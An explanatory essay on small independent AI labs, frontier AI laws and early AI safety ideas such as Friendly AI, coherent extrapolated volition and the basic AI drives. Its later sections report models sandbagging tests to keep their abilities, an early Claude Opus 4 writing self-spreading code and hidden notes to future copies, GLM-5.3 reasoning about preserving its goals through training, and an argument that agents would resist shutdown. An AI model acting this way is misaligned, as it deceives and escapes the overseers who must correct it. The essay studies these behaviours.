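The 20 companies made their promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to assess the risks of its most advanced models and to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. It promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. It also agreed to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them.

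Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Samsung. Four more joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025): the chipmaker Nvidia, the American startup Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

Among the signatories, Magic comes closest to being a small independent lab, followed by Inflection AI, one of the original 16. Magic builds AI that writes software, which it sees as a route to general AI, and had about two dozen staff in 2024. Inflection made a personal assistant, and Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what the signatories have published, lists an "AGI Readiness Policy" from Magic and nothing from Inflection.

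None of the labs from Cycorp to Keen Technologies signed the commitments. This isn't very damning, because the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and these labs had none. Safe Superintelligence, which started a month after the summit, did not join in February 2025 either.

### The legal thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, classifies AI developers by compute and revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

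If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the compute test's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. Marek Rosa's $10 million for GoodAI would have paid for about 7% of that. Nearly all the small labs of the past four decades would have been far below the threshold.

All frontier developers in California must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Frontier developers must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. When they release a model, they must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses.

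The more demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

The revenue test was a late addition to the bill. According to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025), a $100 million threshold would avoid over-burdening smaller startups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to another Assembly analysis. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits.

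New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

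The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law in July 2026. The version from before the governor signed it has the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same 72-hour limit. The main difference is that large frontier developers must pay for an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that the audits and some other duties start only in 2028.

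The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ calculations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", or potential harm on a very large scale. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. At the prices assumed above, 10²⁵ calculations cost about $14 million, so a well-funded small lab could easily exceed that threshold.

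The Act's threshold is ten times lower than California's, but the Act generally doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on the market. A lab that never releases a model can therefore mostly ignore the Act.

### A lab with billions and no revenue

An imaginary lab in California has raised $5 billion, sells nothing and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, which costs about $280 million at the same assumed prices. The lab passes the compute test in all three states but fails the revenue test, because money from investors is not revenue. SB 53 doesn't define gross revenue, but even if interest counted, $5 billion at 4% would earn only $200 million a year.

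| Law | Duties while the model stays inside the lab | Further duties on release | What the lab avoids by having no revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical incidents within 15 days; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protect safety staff who report dangers | Publish basic facts about the model | Safety framework, risk summaries, fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None if all the work is outside New York; otherwise report incidents within 72 hours and make no misleading statements | Publish basic facts, if the model is available in New York | Safety framework, risk summaries, registration, fines |
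| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 (based on the version before signing) | Report incidents within 72 hours; make no misleading statements | Publish basic facts about the model | Safety framework, risk summaries, annual audit |
| EU AI Act | Generally none | If released in the EU: evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model, supply documentation | Nothing |

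California's duties apply to a developer as soon as it starts a training run with which it intends to pass the threshold. But the fines in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers, so if the imaginary lab hid an incident, it would break the law but not face a fine under it.

The protection for safety staff is stronger. In California, an employee could sue a lab that punished them for reporting a danger, and the court could order the lab to stop and award legal fees. New York's Act has no equivalent section. A lab of 50 people might have only two or three employees whose job is to manage these risks, so this protection depends on very few people.

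California counts the revenue of any company that controls the lab, so the same lab would be a large frontier developer if Google owned it. If Google held only a minority stake without control, its revenue would not count. An independent lab can therefore have fewer legal duties than a lab with the same model and budget that a large company controls.

Safe Superintelligence resembles the imaginary lab in that it has raised over $7 billion and released no product. It has not said how much compute it has used for training, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations.

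### Should small developers be exempt?

The best argument for exempting small labs is that a safety framework takes about as much work to write at a lab of ten people as at a lab of 1,000, and one full-time compliance officer would be a tenth of the smaller lab's staff. If the rules drove such labs out, the large companies would face less competition. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A lab with little compute is also probably less dangerous than one with a lot.

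It would also be hard to regulate every project. The ones that Fitzgerald and colleagues found were based in 23 countries, with only 13 projects in California and four in New York. Thirty-three had published at least some of their code, so other people could continue the work anywhere. The researchers suggested that policymakers might do better to focus on the larger projects.

But a model's danger doesn't depend on its owner's sales. SB 53 itself acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require new legislation. The 2020 survey gives little reason to think that most small labs will take up safety work without being asked.

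A compute threshold could miss one of these labs if it found much better algorithms, because it could then build a very capable system without reaching 10²⁶ operations. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention that a small, underfunded group might "get lucky" and build general AI first. This seems unlikely, since the labs' search for better algorithms has gone badly so far, but if it happened, the state laws would not require the lab to tell anyone.

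The compute exemption still seems sensible. Without it, regulators would have to supervise dozens of hobbyists and tiny companies, nearly all of them harmless, in the hope of finding a dangerous one. Reviewing the threshold occasionally is probably better, and California requires its Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

The revenue exemption is much harder to defend. It matters only for developers that have already passed the compute test, and a lab that can spend over $100 million on one training run can afford to write a safety framework. One advantage of using revenue is that a developer knows last year's figure before it starts training, whereas the cost of compute can be disputed, especially if an investor supplies the chips. But New York's original spending test would have covered the imaginary lab. The Department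 of Technology could recommend a similar test, since SB 53 requires it to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced" ones, and a lab with $5 billion is clearly well resourced.

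## What safety ideas came from the early labs?

The best-known safety ideas from the early labs are Friendly AI, coherent extrapolated volition and the basic AI drives. All three came from reasoning about systems that nobody had built. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build such a system at OpenCog, thought people would learn more about safety from early working versions. In 2012, he and a colleague published nine safety measures based partly on his work at OpenCog.

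### How the Singularity Institute stopped building AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, internet entrepreneurs who provided the early money. Until 2006, the institute said in its tax filings that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

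In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled believing at sixteen that he only had to build a powerful self-improving system and it would turn out friendly by itself. He attributed this belief to a "huge philosophical blunder" about how morality worked. In February 1999 he was still discussing an AI with no fixed goal, which would work out for itself what was worth pursuing. *Comparative AI disasters* (Yudkowsky, 1999) contrasts this design with an AI that starts with the goal of maximising joy.

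He acknowledged the problem at twenty, at about the time he founded the institute. Greater intelligence makes a system better at reaching its goal but doesn't improve the goal. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Its programmers might not be able to correct the mistake, because a system that can rewrite itself and has a fixed goal would stop anyone from changing that goal. A lab that built the AI before working on its goals could therefore be too late to fix them.

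The institute gradually gave up trying to build AI. In July 2001 it started a programming language called Flare, intended for an AI that would improve itself, but dropped it to concentrate on friendliness, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the institute's Wikipedia article. In 2004 Yudkowsky still planned to build an AI if he could solve the harder problems first. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company Novamente provided the first funding for OpenCog, and Goertzel became the institute's director of research. The institute lost interest in OpenCog after a change of leadership. Goertzel wrote that by 2010 its researchers were doing no practical work on general AI.

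That is probably the best date for the end of building, but the ambition to build lasted longer. According to notes from Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky was going to a conference partly to make the contacts he would need to build a Friendly AI team "down the line".

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) devotes nearly 280 pages to how to design an AI whose makers could still correct its goals after getting them wrong. It does not cover how to make the system intelligent and says little about which goals to give it.

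The design starts from the difference between a system's final goals and the subgoals that serve them. A system whose final goal is to reduce malaria might decide to drain swamps, and it can drop that subgoal if it doesn't work. But it has no reason to drop a badly worded final goal, because it judges everything else by that goal.

Yudkowsky's solution was to have the AI treat its final goal as an estimate of a target outside itself, roughly what its programmers were trying to describe. Their instructions then become evidence about that target. If a programmer says "that isn't what we meant", the AI learns more about the target, and accepting the correction helps the AI reach it.

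The AI would also examine what caused the programmers to write the goal as they did. If it found that a line of code came from a typing error or a mistaken philosophical belief, it would have grounds to distrust that line. Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* summarises the claim that such a system could overcome errors in its final goals, the structure of its goal system and the philosophy behind them.

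A safeguard called a "controlled ascent" would also let the programmers ask the AI to delay a very rapid increase in its intelligence while they caught up. Yudkowsky expected this to work because the AI would agree with the reason for it, and he didn't want to rely on restraints against the AI's own wishes. The essay *What is Friendly AI?* describes the task as building an AI whose nature people would have no trouble relating to.

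The main objection is that nobody knew how to turn this into a program. The AI needs a rule for deciding what counts as evidence about its goal, including whose statements count and what to do if someone has deceived or threatened the programmers. If that rule is wrong, the AI may use it to reject the correction that would fix it. The design therefore replaces the problem of specifying the goal with the problem of specifying the rule. This may be easier, since a rough rule could allow many mistakes to be corrected. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self had not got the theory right on the first try, "not even close".

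Yudkowsky developed the idea of Friendly AI through reasoning alone, although he intended to build it. The institute made it the centre of its research. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind, called the document "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Researchers now mostly use the term "alignment" instead, but they still work on making AI systems accept correction, which they now call corrigibility.

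### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a friendly system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He called this the easiest part of the problem to explain and warned readers that it was fun to argue about.

Yudkowsky began with the example of a man named Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Handing him box A follows his instructions without giving him what he wants. Fred's volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

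The AI would do the same for everyone, on much harder questions. It would start with a model of each person's mind and work out what that person would want if they knew more and had more time to think. It would also take into account the kind of person they wished to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wants to become someone who doesn't hate, the AI would not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. It would also predict how people would influence each other as they matured together.

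These predictions would often be uncertain, so the AI would keep track of spread (how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are), muddle (how far those wishes contradict each other) and distance (how hard it would be to explain them to the person today). The AI would then look for agreement between people, but a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about.

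The last step was for the AI to use the result to replace itself. Its first program would only be a way to find out what program humanity wanted to run, which might be a different AI or no AI at all. Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky realised that he had confused this first program with a description of a pleasant future. He decided that his rules about levels of agreement mostly belonged to that description, and said he might scrap the whole theory in 2005.

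He chose such a roundabout method mainly because he thought that programmers had no right to more influence over the future than anyone else, and that a fixed list of moral principles would preserve their mistakes. People who wrote such a list in an age of slavery might not have prohibited slavery.

The main objection is that people's wishes may not converge, however much they learn. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, saw no strong reason to expect convergence. They added that choosing among the many ways to extrapolate those wishes would take subtle human judgements. If two reasonable versions gave different answers, the programmers who picked between them would have the extra influence that Yudkowsky wanted to deny them.

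Yudkowsky replied that if humanity's wishes were too chaotic, the system should call a programmer or shut down safely. This helps when the AI finds no answer, but less so when it finds a clear answer by a bad method. He also hoped that different reasonable starting points might lead to the same result, but he didn't claim to know that they would.

Goertzel preferred to have people work out shared values themselves. In his proposal, coherent blended volition, groups with opposed views would explore possible futures together until they had a set of values that each group felt included enough of its own. He modeled this on a method of talks that had helped to end apartheid in South Africa. This is easier to imagine happening, though agreement among all of humanity would be much harder to reach than agreement within one country.

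Coherent extrapolated volition also came from reasoning alone, and nobody has come close to building it. The institute was still studying it in 2012, and philosophers and AI researchers have discussed it widely.

### The basic AI drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro ran a small company called Self-Aware Systems. In March 2008, he told the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis, that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. He claimed that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would try to protect itself, preserve its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its makers had designed it to do. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) summarizes the argument.

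The argument assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome o a number for how good it is. For each action a, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that a leads to it, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

It then takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose U is the number of chess games that the robot wins. It expects to play another 10,000 games and win 70% of them, so staying on is worth 7,000. If its operator switches it off, it wins no more games, which is worth 0. Now suppose that it could resist, at a cost equal to 100 wins, with a probability q of success. Resisting is better if

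q × 7,000 > 100,

which means that a chance of success above about 1.4% is enough. The robot doesn't need to fear death or value its own existence. It protects itself because it can't win games while it is off.

Goal preservation follows in a similar way. Suppose the operator wants to replace U with V, the number of games of checkers won. The robot has not changed yet, so it compares its two possible futures by U. If it keeps U, it will later choose the plan that is best for chess. If it accepts V, it will choose the plan that is best for checkers. By definition, no plan produces more expected chess wins than the best one for chess:

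EU(best plan for U) ≥ EU(best plan for V).

Accepting the change therefore cannot lead to more chess wins and usually leads to far fewer. The robot would refuse it for much the same reason a pacifist would refuse a pill that made them want to kill.

Omohundro expected AI systems to guard their goals, except in three cases. The first is a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for having a utility function of zero. The second is a utility function that takes up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Carl Shulman suggested the third, in which an agent might gain by adopting a real desire for revenge and showing it to its enemies, because this would make its threats credible.

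Omohundro used an argument from economics to explain why an AI would become such an agent. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If you pay $1 for each move to a city you prefer, three moves bring you back to where you started with $3 less. Companies and animals lose such weaknesses only when a competitor exploits them. Omohundro thought that a self-improving AI would look for all its weaknesses in advance and remove them, so it would come to behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

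Omohundro derived the drives by reasoning, mostly from economics, and his chess robot was imaginary. The idea spread further than the other two. Shulman wrote a paper on the drives for the Singularity Institute in 2010, according to EA Forum's *Basic AI drive*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and they are now more often called instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that people in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

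### Are real systems like the chess robot?

One objection is that real AI systems are not expected-utility maximisers. An ordinary chess program compares only board positions, so it can't take its off switch into account and won't try to stop anyone from unplugging it, even if that means losing the game. People aren't expected-utility maximisers either, as Yudkowsky pointed out on a mailing list in 2004, so a system can evidently be intelligent without being one. Developers reward a language model for good answers during training, but they don't give it a list of outcomes with a numerical value for each.

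Omohundro's argument about weaknesses only partly answers this. He argues that a system with circular preferences can lose money, but not that the system will notice or care enough to rebuild itself. His company's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes the drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. This claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how hard the drives are to contradict.

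Jeff Hawkins, who founded Numenta to copy the brain's neocortex, objected on different grounds. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains* he argued that the neocortex builds a model of the world, while older parts of the brain produce fear, hunger and the wish to reproduce. He compared the neocortex to a map, which people can use to trade or to make war but which has no goals of its own. A machine that copied only the neocortex would therefore have no desire to survive or to rule people unless its designers put one in. He also doubted that such a machine could become superintelligent overnight, since it would have to learn about the world through experience, which takes time. Hawkins was unusual in arguing against the worry at length, since very few projects in the 2020 survey openly dismissed it.

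Critics of Hawkins usually cite the chess robot, which resists being switched off even though it has no fear or hunger. A machine that only models the world may well be safe, but most customers will want one that does things, and somebody has to give that machine a goal. Hawkins answered that a disaster would need a machine that ignored later instructions and could also defeat every attempt to stop it, and he thought both unlikely. Today's systems can't defeat every attempt to stop them, but this becomes less reassuring as systems become more capable. If Omohundro's argument is right, a maximiser would ignore later instructions, so Hawkins needs a reason to think that real systems won't behave like maximisers.

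Tests of language models now give some evidence on this. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. In 2025, its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose in a test so that nobody would remove abilities it needed for a long-term goal. This is close to the chess robot's reason for protecting itself. But how deceptive the model was depended heavily on the goals in its instructions, and some of these instructions said that nothing except the goal mattered. Such a test checks whether the model behaves rather like a maximiser when told to.

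Models also schemed when Apollo left out the strong wording. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* found that more capable models schemed more on average, with or without that wording. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. The increase in scheming with capability fits Omohundro's prediction, but results varied widely between tasks, and on some of them the more capable models schemed less, which doesn't look much like convergence on a single design. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo judged in November 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one of the strongest models of the time, was probably not able to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

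The closest evidence on goal preservation came in October 2026, in Højmark and Newman's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading Apollo's transcripts of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, during standard tests, they noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect its later training. For example, it considered that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more common. When deciding what to do, it sometimes took into account what kind of agent it wanted to be. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to produce this reasoning.

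GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well until training ended, and then pursue those goals.

This is some evidence for Omohundro's conclusion, since a model without an explicit utility function considered how to preserve its goals. It is weaker evidence for his explanation. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit developed from reward-seeking and from elaborate reasoning about what each training task was testing. OpenAI has found similar reasoning in its own models, some of it so convoluted that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. None of this requires a model to have found and removed inconsistencies in its preferences. The model also considered preserving its goals only occasionally, whereas the chess robot would refuse a change of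 goal every time.

The objection that real systems are not maximisers is correct, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2008. Quite different systems sometimes reason as the drives predict. Hawkins thought designers would have to build in the desire, but the designers of these systems didn't have to.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel (2002) argued that the morality of AI systems would start to matter once they had general intelligence. After he wrote about his work on OpenCog in 2010, readers influenced by the Singularity Institute told him they hoped the project would fail so that it didn't kill everybody. He replied with an essay on what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced general AI without a proof of its safety will very probably cause human extinction. IEET, a technology-ethics institute, also published the essay.

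Goertzel said he had never found a clear written argument for this claim, so he put one together himself from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
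4. If such an AI doesn't have a provably friendly design, it will probably not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first premise plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values were robust because they have changed a great deal over history and taken many forms. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible, but he didn't expect one until an AI had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. He could not say how likely it was that a takeoff from an apparently friendly AI would end badly, and thought researchers could find out only by experimenting with early systems.

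Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists keep revising, and it needs a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody has. His own design for a provably safe system, GOLEM, needed far too much computing power to run. If such a proof is impossible, waiting for it means never building general AI, and Goertzel thought many people would then die of diseases that AI could cure. He worried more about people using early systems to do harm.

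The institute's best answer is that the usual scientific method of building something and learning from its failures doesn't work if the first serious failure kills everyone. In 2004 Yudkowsky argued that building a dangerous AI takes much less understanding than building a friendly one, and that faster computers would keep making a dangerous one easier to build. An AI improving itself might also make a million changes to its own code, any one of which could damage its goals. In this view, early systems that seem friendly offer no reassurance, because they are too weak for their mistakes to matter.

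If each of the four premises had a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, the conclusion would have a 24% chance of being true. Goertzel would then be right that nobody had shown extinction to be "highly likely", but a 24% risk would still be enough to justify caution. He replied, fairly, that showing something to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely, but he had no estimate of his own low enough to make caution unnecessary.

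Events since then have supported Goertzel's method more than the institute's. AI systems have improved over years rather than days, and researchers have learned a lot about deception and goal preservation by testing systems that were too weak to do much damage. Nobody has produced a provably friendly design. But the institute's claim was about systems that people could not stop, and no such system has existed so far. Goertzel listed Bostrom among the well-informed people who rejected the Scary Idea, but four years later Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued that advanced AI could be a major threat to human survival. Goertzel (2015) disputed that book too, including its suggestion that governments might limit the work to a few approved researchers.

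The two sides were closer than the name "Scary Idea" suggests. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel and the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed that humanity was on a risky course but disagreed about whether building general AI early would make it riskier.

### The nine ways

Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who worked with him at Novamente, set out an alternative to proof in 2012. They thought that nobody could guarantee the behaviour of a mind far more intelligent than a person, but that developers could improve the odds. They proposed nine ways to do this:

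1. Give the AI all the abilities that people use in ethics, such as empathy, habit, reasoning from principles and memory of similar situations.
2. Teach it ethics through experience, at a level that suits its development. It should learn to share before it learns theories of justice.
3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals, more explicit than a person's.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.
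5. Connect it to the "Global Brain", their term for the network of people, computers and the internet.
6. Help people with opposed views to work out shared values that could guide it.
7. Build a community of AIs that can correct any member that starts to go wrong.
8. Develop AI software and the theory of AI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Build advanced general AI sooner rather than later.

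The list drew partly on a real project, OpenCog, which already had an explicit goal system. Its developers planned to have human players teach ethics to its characters in a video game. But little of the safety work existed yet. The characters' goals included keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, and Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that they had not chosen these to promote friendliness. The seventh measure would need a system for translating one AI's thoughts into a form that another could inspect, which had been designed but not built.

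Several of the measures depend on a slow takeoff. Goertzel and Pitt accepted that a community of AIs could not restrain a member that suddenly became much more powerful than the rest. The fourth measure, which puts an AI in contact with many people, is almost the opposite of the isolation that others had proposed. This contact might keep the AI's values closer to people's, but it would also give an AI with bad values more chances to manipulate them.

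OpenCog's open code raised a similar problem, because outsiders could find flaws in it but could also copy it and build something dangerous. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that they could not weigh the risks rigorously, but they preferred openness, partly because they distrusted small groups that claimed to know what was best for everyone. Goertzel later argued for decentralised AI as a check on development races.

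The ninth measure, building general AI sooner rather than later, is the most controversial. Its two proponents reasoned that computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas would produce slower progress in 2012 than in 2022. Starting early would give work on ethics more time to keep up, before people who cared less about it could "rush ahead with brute force approaches". The weakness is that early work can also speed up everyone else, especially if the developers publish the code. The conclusion was also convenient for the proponents, who were already building general AI, though they were open about that.

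They were right that brute force would become important, as the success of large neural networks showed. Starting early didn't help much, because OpenCog never became capable enough for anyone to learn from it how a general AI behaves. Large labs now do something similar to the second and fifth measures when they train language models on text from the internet and then on people's ratings of the models' answers. The labs probably arrived at these methods independently, to make the models useful.

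## What did EleutherAI and Conjecture add?

EleutherAI gave outside researchers large language models to study, and Conjecture did early work on a method for finding concepts inside such models. Unlike Yudkowsky and Omohundro in the 2000s, both groups could study existing capable systems. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online group of volunteers. In 2022, two of its three founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, started the London company Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour, who had run a cryptocurrency software firm.

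EleutherAI and Conjecture are imperfect examples of small independent general-AI labs. EleutherAI set out to copy an existing model, and Conjecture said it aimed to solve alignment, although it later described its approach as a slower path to general AI.

### How volunteers reproduced large language models

In 2020 OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-3 but did not release the model. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told the US Senate that the group's founders expected technologies like GPT-3 to be the future of AI. They thought that keeping the model private hindered research on what such models could do and where they failed. Leahy, Black and Leo Gao therefore opened a server on Discord, a chat service, for people who wanted to build an equivalent in public.

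In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe how the group worked. It had no formal members, and most of the early participants were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. Anyone could read nearly all the discussion. Someone with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers, and could ask for a share of the donated compute once the project had a clear plan. A few people with hardly any background in computer science were leading projects within weeks.

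OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text either, so the volunteers assembled their own 800-gigabyte dataset, called the Pile. They published it on New Year's Day 2021, and the next day EleutherAI announced a collaboration with CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company. Google also donated compute.

The models came out over about a year. A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and having more of them usually makes a model more capable. GPT-Neo had up to 2.7 billion parameters, GPT-J had 6 billion, and GPT-NeoX, released in early 2022, had 20 billion. When released, each was the largest English-language model of its kind that anyone could download, apart from Megatron-LM, which had 11 billion parameters but performed much worse. The volunteers never fully reached their original goal, as their largest model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion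 parameters.

Relying on volunteers and working in public caused problems for EleutherAI. Volunteers lost interest or delivered work late, and better-funded groups could take an idea from the public discussion and publish it first. Phang and colleagues also admitted that some research might do more harm than good if it spread, and that a group working in public could not check every conversation for such research. EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff.

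### The case for release

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that publishing a model like GPT-3 would make the world safer. Some safety research requires access to the model itself, because researchers who can only send it questions cannot examine its internals. Some abilities also appear only in large models, so smaller ones are not always good substitutes. GPT-3 had been in use for a while without causing a catastrophe, which EleutherAI took as strong evidence that models of its size could not cause one. Researchers could therefore study them safely before anyone built something more dangerous.

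EleutherAI also thought keeping the model secret would achieve very little. It estimated that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper, which showed everyone that a simple design worked if it was large enough. It cited six large models from other well-funded developers to show how widely the ability to build them was already spreading. If volunteers with donated compute could build such a model, a government or a rich company certainly could. EleutherAI expected a small number of very dangerous actors to do nearly all the harm, and it thought nobody could keep the technology from them.

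Critics also worried that propagandists would use open models to flood the internet with false text. EleutherAI answered that troll farms could already do this cheaply, and that society had to learn to cope with it, as it had with faked photographs.

The obvious objection to releasing a model is that it helps people who want to make AI more capable, and they far outnumber safety researchers. *Publication decisions for large language models* gives some idea of how large this effect might be. It estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX about two months sooner (range: one to six months), while Meta would have finished its own 175-billion-parameter model only about two weeks sooner (range: one to six weeks). These are one person's guesses, and the ranges are wide, but it makes sense that published code saves less time for a company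 with many experienced engineers.

If that is right, EleutherAI's releases probably did little to speed up the leading developers, who already had larger models. The releases helped everyone else more. Once a model's parameters are public, people can adapt it to new tasks without paying to train it from scratch, and some of EleutherAI's supporters cared more about this than about safety. People from its community also contributed to other open systems, including the image generator Stable Diffusion.

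EleutherAI's models also benefited safety research. Researchers used GPT-J to study where a language model stores facts and how to change them. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models with copies saved at many points during training, along with the order of their training data. This let outsiders study how an ability develops, which is impossible with only the finished model.

On balance, the releases of 2021 and 2022 seem defensible. But the argument for them doesn't justify releasing every later model, because it relied on a similar model having already been in use without disaster. EleutherAI accepted that there was a limit and said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters. That is 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX, so the limit gave no guidance about the models people were likely to build. Nobody can recall a model after publishing it, and users can retrain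 it to remove its safeguards. EleutherAI now works on safeguards that would survive such retraining.

### Conjecture's policy on dangerous findings

Conjecture handled its own research in nearly the opposite way. It started with eight people and raised about $10 million, mostly from technology investors, including Daniel Gross, who later co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In July 2022 it published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading. The policy covered only information that would help people build more capable AI sooner.

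Every Conjecture project had to be secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while a private one was open to named groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation. Any technical project that might conceivably improve AI capabilities was supposed to start as secret. A private project could become public only if everyone working on it and a strong majority of a group of trusted outsiders agreed. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky as one of those outsiders.

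The company kept lists short because telling everyone everything would probably lead to a leak. If each person has a probability p of keeping all the company's secrets, and people leak independently, the chance that n people all keep them is pⁿ. For 30 people, that chance is 74% if each is 99% reliable, but only 21% if each is 95% reliable.

The policy covered published techniques as well as new discoveries. Staff were not supposed to reveal that Conjecture was using, or even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster, because this could draw other developers' attention to it. Anyone who leaked deliberately, including the founders, would lose their job. But staff could say that they were keeping secrets and explain why.

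This is more consistent with EleutherAI's releases than it looks. EleutherAI had argued that the method for building GPT-3 was already known, while Conjecture mainly worried about giving people methods they didn't have. Leahy had also found it difficult to handle dangerous ideas on a public chat server.

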